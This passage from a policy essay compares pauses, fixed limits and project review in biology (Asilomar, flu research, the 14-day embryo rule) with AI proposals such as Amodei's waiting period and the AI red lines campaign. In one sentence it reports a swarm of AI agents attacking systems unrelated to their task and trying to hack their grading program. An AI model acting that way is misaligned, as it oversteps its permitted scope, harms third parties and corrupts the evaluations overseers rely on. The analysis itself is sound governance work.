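| Putting random pieces of mammal or bird DNA into bacteria | Moderate: gloves and lower air pressure inside the room, and only with weakened bacteria |
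| Making an established human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Moderate or high, depending on the pathogen; high means airlocks, showers and treated waste |
| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or toxin genes; growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that can make harmful products | None sufficient yet, so nobody should do it |

Biologists could now do most of the tumour-virus experiments from the 1974 letter if they used moderate containment and weakened bacteria. Experiments with toxin genes stayed off limits, and large cultures were now off limits too. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in Issues in Science and Technology, describe this as extending the moratorium, which is true of the experiments in the last row of the table but not of the whole field.

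The most useful idea at the meeting was the biological barrier, which meant altering the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. Sealed rooms depend on people following the rules, and people make mistakes. Berg and colleagues expected biological barriers to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". They acknowledged that risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they called the assignments interim and proposed annual workshops to revise them. They also said that molecular biologists didn't usually study how bacteria survive in the wild and would need help from people who did.

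The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in the summer of 1976. Each type of experiment received a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK1, researchers used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human gut. At EK2, they used a version so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab. At EK3, feeding tests in animals also had to confirm this.

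A litre of dense culture holds around 10<sup>12</sup> bacteria. If someone poured it down a sink, about 10,000 would survive even at a survival rate of one in 100 million. The guidelines therefore required both kinds of barrier, and the Asilomar participants had good reason to treat large volumes separately.

### What hindsight shows

The feared accidents didn't happen. Researchers at the NIH tested one of the main worries by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. In 1979 they reported that mice fed the bacteria didn't become infected. The NIH had already begun to relax the guidelines by then, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions. The agency is now drafting a policy to replace the guidelines.

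The 1974 pause was reasonable, because nobody had the evidence to judge the risk at the time and most of the work was delayed by only about seven months. Experiments that had to wait for the weakened bacteria were delayed longer. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was too harsh when he attacked the whole exercise within a few years as a scare over nothing. But the results of the 1970s show only that an accident with a laboratory strain was unlikely to start an epidemic, not that recombinant DNA is safe in the hands of someone who wants to cause one.

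In the years around Asilomar, the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret programme to develop biological weapons, in breach of the 1972 convention. Its scientists later used genetic engineering to deliberately make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the same kind of work that the committee had asked everyone to put off.

### Two readings of Asilomar

Many scientists remember Asilomar as proof that researchers can govern themselves. When the American government declined to regulate embryonic stem cell research comprehensively, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) used recombinant DNA research as the model for governing the field without such regulation. Berg later attributed Asilomar's success to a focused discussion of plausible risks that technical experts could address.

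Critics object to that focus. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) collect more than four decades of objections to what they call the Asilomar model, in which experts raise the alarm, define the issue as one of technical safety and then write the rules. The public learns about the danger from the people who want to do the research, and regulators are left to catch up. The historian Ben Hurlbut argues that in a democracy, society should decide what a technology is for, rather than leave that decision to people who may profit from it.

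The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The summary statement had only one sentence on commerce, about possible problems with large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, although commercial use was already close. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

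The critics' best evidence is that a follow-up meeting in 2000, attended by many of the original organisers, concluded that the original approach would no longer work. The fight over genetically modified food had shown that promises of containment didn't settle people's objections, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to be neutral judges.

A pause in research needs a question that somebody can answer. Biologists could find out in a few years whether weakened *E. coli* survives in a mouse, but a meeting on whether humanity should engineer life at all would have had no obvious end point. Asilomar's narrow agenda and its lack of public involvement were separate issues, although critics treat them as one fault. The meeting could have included more of the public without becoming endless, since the public debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, kept mostly to laboratory safety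 and ended with an ordinance within months. The National Library of Medicine credits scientists with regulating themselves and says none of the proposed legal controls became law, but the Cambridge ordinance did. Weapons are a harder case, because a published discussion of how to misuse the technique might have helped the people it was meant to stop.

### Two later pauses in virus research

Virologists voluntarily paused research on airborne H5N1 flu in January 2012, during the dispute over publishing the papers on it. The 39 scientists who signed the pledge included the leaders of both groups that had made the altered viruses. They promised to stop for 60 days but waited a year.

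The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014. In federal laboratories that summer, workers had been exposed to live anthrax and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom. The White House stopped new funding for a class of gain-of-function research while advisers worked out a policy.

| | Recombinant DNA | Influenza researchers' halt | US funding pause |
|---|---|---|---|
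| Length | About 7 months for most of the work | 12 months | 3 years and 2 months |
| Scope | The two types of experiment in the 1974 letter | Making highly pathogenic H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and experiments on the viruses already altered | New federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air, in mammals |
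| Who had to comply | Scientists everywhere, by request | The signatories, by their own promise | Recipients of federal money; the government asked others to stop voluntarily |
| What ended it | The containment scale agreed at Asilomar, followed by NIH guidelines | The researchers' own decision, once the World Health Organization and some governments had set safety conditions; those with US funding had to wait for American rules | A new federal process for reviewing such projects |

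The influenza halt was narrow, and only a few laboratories could do the work. Its weakness was that the same people decided when it started, what it covered and when it ended. It also produced discussion and guidance but very little new evidence about the risk, because the signatories hadn't asked for experiments that would provide it.

The funding pause was more forceful but less precise. It initially stopped 21 projects, including some on MERS meant to help develop treatments, and the NIH later exempted 10 of the 21. A commissioned study of risks and benefits ran to more than a thousand pages, and officials then took well over a year to turn the advice into a policy. Laboratories abroad that received no American money could have continued throughout. Even so, the pause ended in a defined process, unlike the NIH's 2025 suspension of about 40 projects, which stayed in place when the new policy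 arrived.

### Principles without a pause

AI researchers held their own Asilomar meeting in January 2017, at the same conference centre. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, organised it. The meeting produced the 23 voluntary Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of people have since signed.

Blue and Hogan find the principles vague and sometimes incoherent. One gives the goal of AI research as "beneficial" rather than "undirected" intelligence, but a system might do good or harm whether or not it is directed. Another protects the data people generate but not the data companies gather about them. The meeting was by invitation, and prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. Blue and Hogan also object that the organisers were promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far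 future should be a leading priority, and that this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

Their complaint about distant dangers looked stronger in 2024 than it does now that AI agents have attacked real targets during tests. Their complaint about commercial interests has held up better. They cite Berg's own 2008 warning that public scientists should find common cause with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". His warning describes AI in 2017 fairly well.

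Another, simpler problem is that the 23 principles didn't specify which training runs AI companies should cancel, whereas the 1974 letter specified which experiments biologists had to postpone.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while they and outside experts developed shared safety protocols. The institute also called on governments to step in if the laboratories wouldn't stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

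No leading developer announced a pause, and no government intervened. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, had set up a new AI company that month. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, later raised a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone competently or to act for long without help, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He had an obvious interest in thinking so. But it is fair to ask how the time would be used in any pause, and Berg's committee had answered that question with a plan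 to test the hazards, develop containment, write guidelines and meet again within months.

### From pausing to pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking for a way to slow down. Their employers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later reached 1,171, and they include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

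This was the closest AI has come to the 1974 letter, because the signatories could have stopped the research. But Berg's committee announced that its members were putting off certain experiments, while the AI employees didn't promise to put off anything and asked only for the ability to slow down later. Their reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the US government.

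In September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI was speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the leaders of several rival companies backed the call, but that the reaction in Washington was cool. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that there were still no new laws by 2 December.

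On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because everyone would lose the benefits. He proposes a law with five parts, including outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The new part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a much stronger model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

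Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

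### How much a wait would slow things down

A waiting period works by making researchers use older tools. Suppose, as a simplification, that the speed of AI research is proportional to the capability of the models researchers use, and that capability would double every *D*<sub>0</sub> days without a wait. With a wait of *W* days, researchers always work with models that are *W* days behind. The doubling time then rises to *D*, where

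D = D<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>W/D</sup>

If capability would otherwise double every 85 days, a 60-day wait lengthens that to about 120 days. If it would double every 30 days, the same wait lengthens that to 60 days. The faster AI improves itself, the more the wait slows it, which fits Amodei's description of the rule as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that damps the chain reaction. But a steady doubling every 60 days is still extremely fast.

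More detailed models also give modest delays. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive about four months later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The two estimates are not independent, since both use a model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. The delays are short because the company's existing models are only slightly worse than the one it has to leave idle.

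Anthropic's six-week delay does even less by this measure. Lifland estimates its effect at two or three days, because research continued while the training run was on hold, but warns that this is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. The time they do provide would still be useful for testing each model before it starts to shape its successors.

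Lifland still wants a full pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. This plan gives more weight to the danger than Amodei's does. Researchers have drafted possible terms for a deal, but the plan depends on the American and Chinese governments wanting one.

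### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit its largest firms. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a company with one huge product can absorb but a firm making many small custom models can't.

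This has some merit, since companies that are ahead have an obvious reason to like rules that slow everyone down. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the November essay.

But Sacks's objection applies to some parts of the plan much more than others. If Congress required embedded evaluators at every firm that adapts a model, small firms would suffer badly. The waiting period would have almost no effect on them, because it applies to companies that train a much stronger frontier model and want to use it to build the next. It would hurt the leader most, since rivals could catch up while its best model sat unused. Congress could address most of the objection by writing a high threshold into the law, as California did with its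 revenue test.

### When pauses hold

The biological pauses had four things in common. Few laboratories could do the work, most of the relevant researchers depended on the same funder, the forbidden experiments were clearly defined, and there was a way for the pause to end. Three cases are enough to suggest that a pause depends on these conditions, but not to prove it.

AI today is most like gene splicing in 1974 in how few laboratories can do the research. Perhaps half a dozen companies can train a frontier model, fewer than the number of laboratories that could splice genes then. But some of these companies are in China, where an American pause would not apply. Biologists in different countries also trusted one another more than these companies do, and they had less to lose if a rival published first than a company has if a rival takes its market.

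Academic biologists had little to gain by cheating, either. A scientist who broke the moratorium could get credit only by publishing the results, which would have revealed the breach. An AI company can benefit from a forbidden model without telling anyone, by using it to write software or design its successor. The Soviet weapons programme could also benefit in secret, because its purpose was to produce bacteria rather than papers. An AI pause therefore needs inspection, which the 1974 moratorium did not. Amodei's embedded evaluators, modelled on the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, are a sensible answer, provided they can report a breach to someone with the power to act.

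AI also lacks a common funder like the NIH, which could enforce the recommendations made at Asilomar. Some agreements between competitors to slow down could also break competition law, which university biologists never had to worry about. Amodei concedes that only legislation can ensure that everyone complies. Until such legislation exists, a company that pauses is relying on its rivals to do the same voluntarily.

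Every AI proposal so far has a serious weakness in how it defines the forbidden work. The 2023 letter gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The waiting period's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is also unclear, so a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, none of them significant. Lifland estimates the delays by generously assuming that the rule catches every small improvement. It is also hard to say what counts as using a model to improve later ones. AI companies have long used models to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips, which Amodei considers unremarkable. If a new model fixes a fault in the training software during its 60 days, someone has to decide whether that broke the rule. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power a company uses for AI research. An inspector could measure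 that more easily, although the company would still have to separate research from serving customers on the same chips.

The moratorium of 1974 had both a condition for ending and a meeting at which to decide whether researchers had met it. The AI proposals tend to have one or the other. A 60-day wait ends on schedule whatever the tests have found, unless an agency steps in. Lifland wants to prevent the most dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to build it safely. He sets no date for this and expects it to take many years. Biologists were able to end their moratorium because they found a physical fix that they could test on mice. An AI company could similarly pause until outside experts had tried and failed to steal its weights. It couldn't yet do the same for alignment, because there is no agreed test for a model to pass.

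## Setting limits that no project may cross

A moratorium lasts until researchers learn to do the work safely. Other limits apply to every project, however safe the work is and however useful the results would be. The best-known example in biology is the 14-day rule, which forbids scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The rule stood for decades with little argument, but an influential British ethics body has now proposed moving the limit. Many scientists and governments want limits of this kind for AI.

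### Where the 14 days came from

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born after in vitro fertilisation (IVF). IVF produces embryos outside the body, and some never reach a womb, so governments had to decide what researchers could do with those embryos. In 1979 a US government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on growing embryos in the lab. Embryos were hard to keep alive at the time, and 14 days seemed more than enough for research, according to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* (2018). The United States never wrote the limit into law, but scientists still use it as a guide, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

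The fullest reasoning came from Britain's Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984), chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo. It declined to say when life or personhood begins, because it thought such questions mix facts with moral judgements. Most members concluded that an embryo deserved some protection in law, though less than a child, and that research could go ahead under licence, but three members dissented.

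The committee accepted that development is continuous and that no stage matters more than another, so it had no biological basis for choosing where licensed research should stop. It still wanted a limit, because "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". Witnesses had proposed many possible limits.

| Proposed limit | Approximate day | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
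| Start of implantation in the womb | 6 | Several groups |
| End of implantation | 11–13 | Medical Research Council; Royal College of Physicians |
| A fixed 14 days | 14 | British Medical Association |
| Start of early neural development | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Neural tube begins to close | 22–23, less a few days for safety | Some of those who thought that only pain mattered |
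| Nervous system begins to function | Unknown, but much later | Others who thought that only pain mattered |

The committee chose 14 days to put the limit just before the primitive streak. The streak is a heap of cells that appears at one end of the embryo's flat disc on about day 15 and marks where the body's main axis will form. Two streaks can form in one disc, and this is the last point at which identical twins can arise, so until then nobody can tell whether an embryo will become one person or two. The committee did not count any time the embryo spent frozen, and recommended that exceeding the limit be a crime.

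The limit also addressed the fear that scientists would one day grow a child entirely outside the body. The committee thought this was too far in the future to predict, but pointed out that its proposal would already make it illegal.

Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers must stop culturing an embryo when the primitive streak appears or at 14 days, whichever comes first. Continuing past 14 days is a criminal offence, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*

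### Why the limit lasted

The 14-day limit is easy to check. A laboratory knows when it fertilised an egg, and it can also look for the primitive streak under a microscope. A lawyer writing in the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* calls the prohibition "about as fascinating as a brick wall", since a client who asks whether it is legal to go past day 14 gets a one-word answer.

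The 14-day rule was also easy to defend to people who disagreed about embryos. Before that point an embryo can still split into twins, which mattered to people concerned with individuality, and its nervous system hasn't begun to form, which mattered to people concerned with pain. By 2018 almost every country whose rules specifically allowed embryo research had some version of the limit, as *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* reports, although no international code required it.

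For a long time, the 14-day limit also did not hold back scientists' work. According to the Progress Educational Trust, human embryos had survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most. IVF clinics had no use for older embryos, so nobody's income depended on growing them past day 14 either. We can therefore learn very little from the rule's first quarter-century about whether researchers would obey a limit that restricted their work.

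### Laboratories reach day 14

That changed in 2016, when a British and an American team kept human embryos alive for up to 14 days. Both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The British team was also complying with the law, as Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021) note in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, so the American team's decision is better evidence of the norm's strength. *The beginning of becoming a human* (2024) adds that in all later published reports, the researchers stress when they stopped, but anyone who went further in secret would be unlikely to publish that. The same paper counts at least one article a year since 2016 that proposes moving the limit.

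Scientists want the extra time because they know little about days 14 to 28. After that, they can study tissue donated after a miscarriage or termination. During these two weeks, the spinal cord develops and other organs start to form. Many congenital disorders also begin then, as the stem cell biologist Robin Lovell-Badge explains in 许 (2026), *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese account of a report in Science.

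In 2021 the ISSCR removed embryo culture past 14 days from its list of forbidden work. A specialised committee could consider each proposal separately where national law allowed the work and the public broadly supported it. The society didn't suggest a new time limit. British scientists still had to stop at 14 days, because professional guidelines can't override an Act of Parliament.

In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) found a "strong case" for extending the limit to at most 30 days, under strict conditions. Its working group had spent 18 months on the question and talked to 110 members of the public. According to 许, the options ran from banning embryo research altogether to abolishing the legal limit and letting the regulator set one for each project. The group also considered three specific dates:

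- 28 days, which would cover the period that scientists can't otherwise study;
- 30 days, which would give them a better chance of seeing the neural tube finish closing;
- 56 days, the usual boundary between embryo and fetus, by which time most major organs have formed.

The public was less supportive of 56 days. Lovell-Badge considers 30 days very safe but acknowledges that pain and awareness are not far off by day 56. It is unclear whether Parliament will act.

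### Revision or broken promise?

Supporters of changing the 14-day limit can quote the Warnock committee's reasoning. The committee chose a date to settle public anxiety, without claiming that day 14 was a natural boundary, and the public may now be less anxious. Embryologists also know more about the early nervous system than they did in 1984, and can be confident that an embryo feels nothing for a long time after day 14. Sugarman recommends working in small steps when a moral harm is uncertain, then relaxing protections that turn out to be unnecessary. The limit also now keeps scientists from learning more about miscarriage and birth defects.

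Ben Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar, agrees that longer experiments would probably produce many discoveries, but says this doesn't justify removing an ethical boundary. Nobody may destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain, for example, even if the person consents and doctors would learn something valuable. The Christian Institute, a religious campaign group that objects to the research itself, called the push for an extension a "moral outrage".

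People who accept embryo research can still feel cheated if the limit moves, because they agreed to the research on the understanding that it would stop at a fixed point. A limit that moves once scientists can reach it never restrained anyone, and the next promise will be harder to believe. Their complaint has some basis in the history. In 1984, witnesses proposed the closing of the neural tube as a reason to stop, but the Nuffield group chose 30 days partly so that scientists could watch the tube finish closing.

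Parliament could still revise the rule without betraying the public's trust, provided it acts as openly as the first committees did. The American and British reports both drew on public meetings and hundreds of letters. Matthews and colleagues want similarly broad deliberation before anyone changes the limit, and conversations with 110 people are a modest start.

The 30-day limit is harder to defend than the decision to revise the old one. The 1984 committee chose its limit because of what happens to the embryo at that point. The new limit depends mostly on what scientists want to observe, with the absence of pain as a safety check, so it is likely to move again when they want to observe later stages. Parliament could avoid this by making the absence of feeling the official reason for the limit, but that would probably allow research well past 30 days, which fewer people want.

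### Embryo models and the missing day count

The 14 days start at fertilisation, but embryo models are never fertilised and can skip the early stages. The primitive streak is no longer a reliable marker either. Lewis and Holm describe incomplete models that undergo something like streak formation without resembling a whole embryo.

The ISSCR's 2025 guidelines set no single limit on how many days a human embryo model may be grown. Researchers propose a time limit for their own model, tied to a developmental milestone, and must go back to the committee to extend it. Researchers may not, under any circumstances, transfer a human embryo model to the uterus of a person or an animal, or grow one to viability in an artificial system.

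The first ban is easy to apply, because transferring a model into a uterus is a distinct act. Viability is much harder to judge. The only direct test of what a model could become is to transfer it, which the guidelines forbid. Scientists could test animal models instead, but Lewis and Holm warn committees not to treat the results as decisive, because implantation and the growth of the placenta differ so much between species.

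Some useful research also comes close to the limit. Two groups recently built models of the womb lining in which human embryos or embryo models can implant, partly to learn why some pregnancies fail. Lewis and Holm want the guidelines to protect short experiments of this kind and to forbid experiments meant to sustain development. This is sensible, but a committee can't inspect a researcher's purpose. Someone who wanted to build an artificial womb could truthfully describe much of the early work as a study of implantation.

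Lewis and Holm mainly object that the ISSCR hasn't given adequate reasons for its limits. It defends the two bans by appealing to a broad international consensus that such experiments are unethical or scientifically pointless. Its general principles, such as research integrity and patient welfare, don't explain why an embryo model should have a time limit. Lewis and Holm suggest several possible reasons, including caution about what the models might become and respect for the range of views on embryos. They also point out that some of the experts who write these rules may have to follow them, which makes published reasoning more important.

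The complaint applies most strongly to the time limits, because a committee has to decide what to do when a researcher asks for another week. It matters less for the ban on transferring embryo models to a uterus, since most people can see why nobody should try to start a pregnancy with one.

### Four tests for a limit

One long-lived rule can't prove what makes limits work, but the history of the 14-day rule suggests four questions to ask about any other:

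- **Visible:** could an outsider see that someone had crossed it?
- **Measurable:** would two honest people agree on whether a project had crossed it?
- **Publicly justified:** has someone published reasons that opponents can examine and dispute?
- **Early:** did people set it before anyone had a commercial interest in crossing it?

### The 2025 call for AI red lines

In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" international limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December.

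The campaign doesn't endorse any specific limit and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include limits on how people use AI, such as for mass surveillance or to impersonate humans, and on what an AI system can do, such as copy itself without permission. The organisers report that the same six areas of danger came up independently at every workshop. That is encouraging, but people can agree that a subject is dangerous long before they agree on a limit. The people who gave evidence on embryo research in 1984, for example, proposed stopping points more than two weeks apart.

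The wording of a limit matters a great deal. One example would forbid anyone to develop an AI system that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of it. Read strictly, this would ban all open-weight models, because nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, signed the call. Signing didn't commit Z.ai to this example, but the company would presumably have strong views on how such a limit was worded.

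### Human control over nuclear launch

Governments have come closest to agreement on limiting AI's role in nuclear weapons. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to commit to this in published policies. The Assembly's reasons included software faults, intrusion, people's tendency to trust automated advice, and the shorter time leaders might have to decide.

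Yet the Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, France and Britain. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that no nuclear-armed state supported it. The Chinese and American statement covers one decision, while the resolution covers the whole system that informs leaders and carries their orders. This difference may explain why France and Britain opposed the resolution even though they also say that they keep humans in control. The nuclear powers were probably also unwilling to let other countries regulate their weapons.

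The narrow version is a good limit in most respects. Its justification is obvious, and no company's business depends on letting software start a nuclear war. But outsiders can't see inside a command system. A leader who has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control, and no inspector could measure how much control the leader has in practice.

### AI that improves itself

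The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also gives the example of a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Leading Chinese and Western scientists asked for a similar limit in Beijing in 2024.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up the same danger. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office reported Burnham's warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

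- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The prime minister read from it at a parliamentary hearing, transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. The institute was highly uncertain how far this would go, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's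 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

These are good reasons for a limit, but Burnham hasn't yet said where it should be. The guardrails describe how a well-run AI industry would behave, but none forbids a particular project. A company could be open about its risks, admit inspectors and keep a working off switch while still handing nearly all of its research to AI. The institute has promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, so a more exact proposal may follow.

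### How the proposals compare

The scores below are judgements, and a more precise definition could improve several of them.

| Limit | Visible | Measurable | Publicly justified | Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human embryo past 14 days | Yes: laboratory records and the streak | Yes: days | Yes, at length | Yes |
| No embryo model in a uterus | Yes: a distinct act | Yes | Partly: an appeal to consensus | Mostly |
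| No embryo model grown to viability | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly |
| No AI that people can't shut down | Only through testing | Partly: easy for one copy, hard for many | Yes | No: companies already publish weights |
| Human control over nuclear launch | No: command systems are secret | Partly: the final decision, but not the quality of control | Yes | Yes, though armed forces have their own interests |
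| No AI self-improvement without human authorisation | No: it happens inside companies | No: "significantly" is undefined | Yes | No |

Justification is the AI proposals' strongest point. The 14-day rule's greatest strength was that in 1984 no laboratory could have reached the limit and no company was trying to, and the AI proposals are weakest on this point. Self-improvement is the hardest case because AI companies have already automated part of their research, and each further step helps them against their rivals. Only the far end of the process, with no human involved, may still be out of reach, so a ban on that would require them to give up the least today.

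AI research could pass from people to machines without any obvious break, but this alone doesn't rule out a precise limit. Embryo development is also continuous, and the Warnock committee set a limit of 14 days, around when the primitive streak appears. A comparable rule for AI might forbid starting a training run above a stated amount of compute until a named person has approved the plan. An inspector could check the amount and the signature, although a signature wouldn't prove that the person had understood the plan.

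Such a rule would probably become inadequate eventually, as the day limit on embryo research did once scientists could make embryo models, which resemble embryos but don't come from a fertilised egg. Developers could improve an AI system without a large training run, for instance by letting it write better software tools for itself. The people who set the limit should therefore publish what it is meant to prevent, so that their successors know how to redraw it.

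## Reviewing projects before they begin

Most research stays well within any fixed limit, so someone still has to judge whether a particular experiment is worth its risks. Biologists often need permission from a university committee, a national licensing body or their funding agency before they start. Most AI research begins without a comparable review.

### Stem cell oversight committees

By 2005 American universities already had institutional review boards (IRBs) to protect people who took part in studies, and other committees to deal with laboratory animals and biosafety. None of them had the job of deciding whether an experiment with human embryonic stem cells was ethically acceptable. The federal government funded little research on these cells and had not set up a regulator for it.

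The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council therefore recommended that every institution doing the research create an Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight (ESCRO) committee. Its members would include experts in developmental biology, stem cells, molecular biology, assisted reproduction, ethics and law, as well as representatives of the public. A small institution could use a larger one's committee.

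Researchers would have to notify the committee even of routine work with existing cell lines. They would need its approval to derive new lines, to put human embryonic stem cells into animals, or to use cells whose donors they could easily identify. The committee would refuse a short list of experiments outright. It would also judge scientific merit, check that donors had properly consented and keep a register of the institution's cell lines and the people using them.

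If a researcher wanted to put human stem cells into the brains of mice, the ESCRO committee would ask whether animal cells would do instead, how many human cells the mice would receive and where the cells might spread. It would also ask whether the mice might acquire characteristics that people value as distinctly human. A separate committee would consider the animals' welfare, and the biosafety committee might have to approve the work too. The IRB might have no role if the cells came from an existing line with anonymous donors.

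That is one reason the 2005 report gave for keeping the new committee separate from the IRB. The other was that the committee's responsibilities went beyond protecting human subjects. Federal rules tell IRBs not to count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research, so an IRB that turned down a study because of what society might do with the results would be exceeding its authority. Jonathan Moreno, who co-chaired the group that wrote the guidelines, was reluctant to add another layer of bureaucracy but thought it justified for such novel and controversial work, according to *Stem cell research needs separate oversight* (2005).

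The guidelines were meant to apply to all human embryonic stem cell research, whoever paid for it, because the issues were "scientific and moral rather than financial". They had no legal force, so their authors hoped that journals and funders would demand proof of compliance. California later required this kind of review by law, including for privately funded work. Elsewhere, a company that ignored the guidelines mainly risked its reputation and chances of publishing.

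### British embryo licences

In Britain, national law requires a licence for each embryo research project. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which Parliament created in 1990, issues the licences. Working without one is a crime for companies and universities alike. The authority's chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and these two groups together must be a minority of the other members.

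A laboratory applies to the HFEA for a licence to do a particular project at a particular site. Outside experts assess the science, inspectors examine the premises and a licence committee decides. The project also needs approval from a research ethics committee. By law, the HFEA must be satisfied that the research is necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in law and can't be done without embryos. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council quoted this demanding test as a model of respect for the embryo. A licence lasts at most three years, and inspectors can return during that time.

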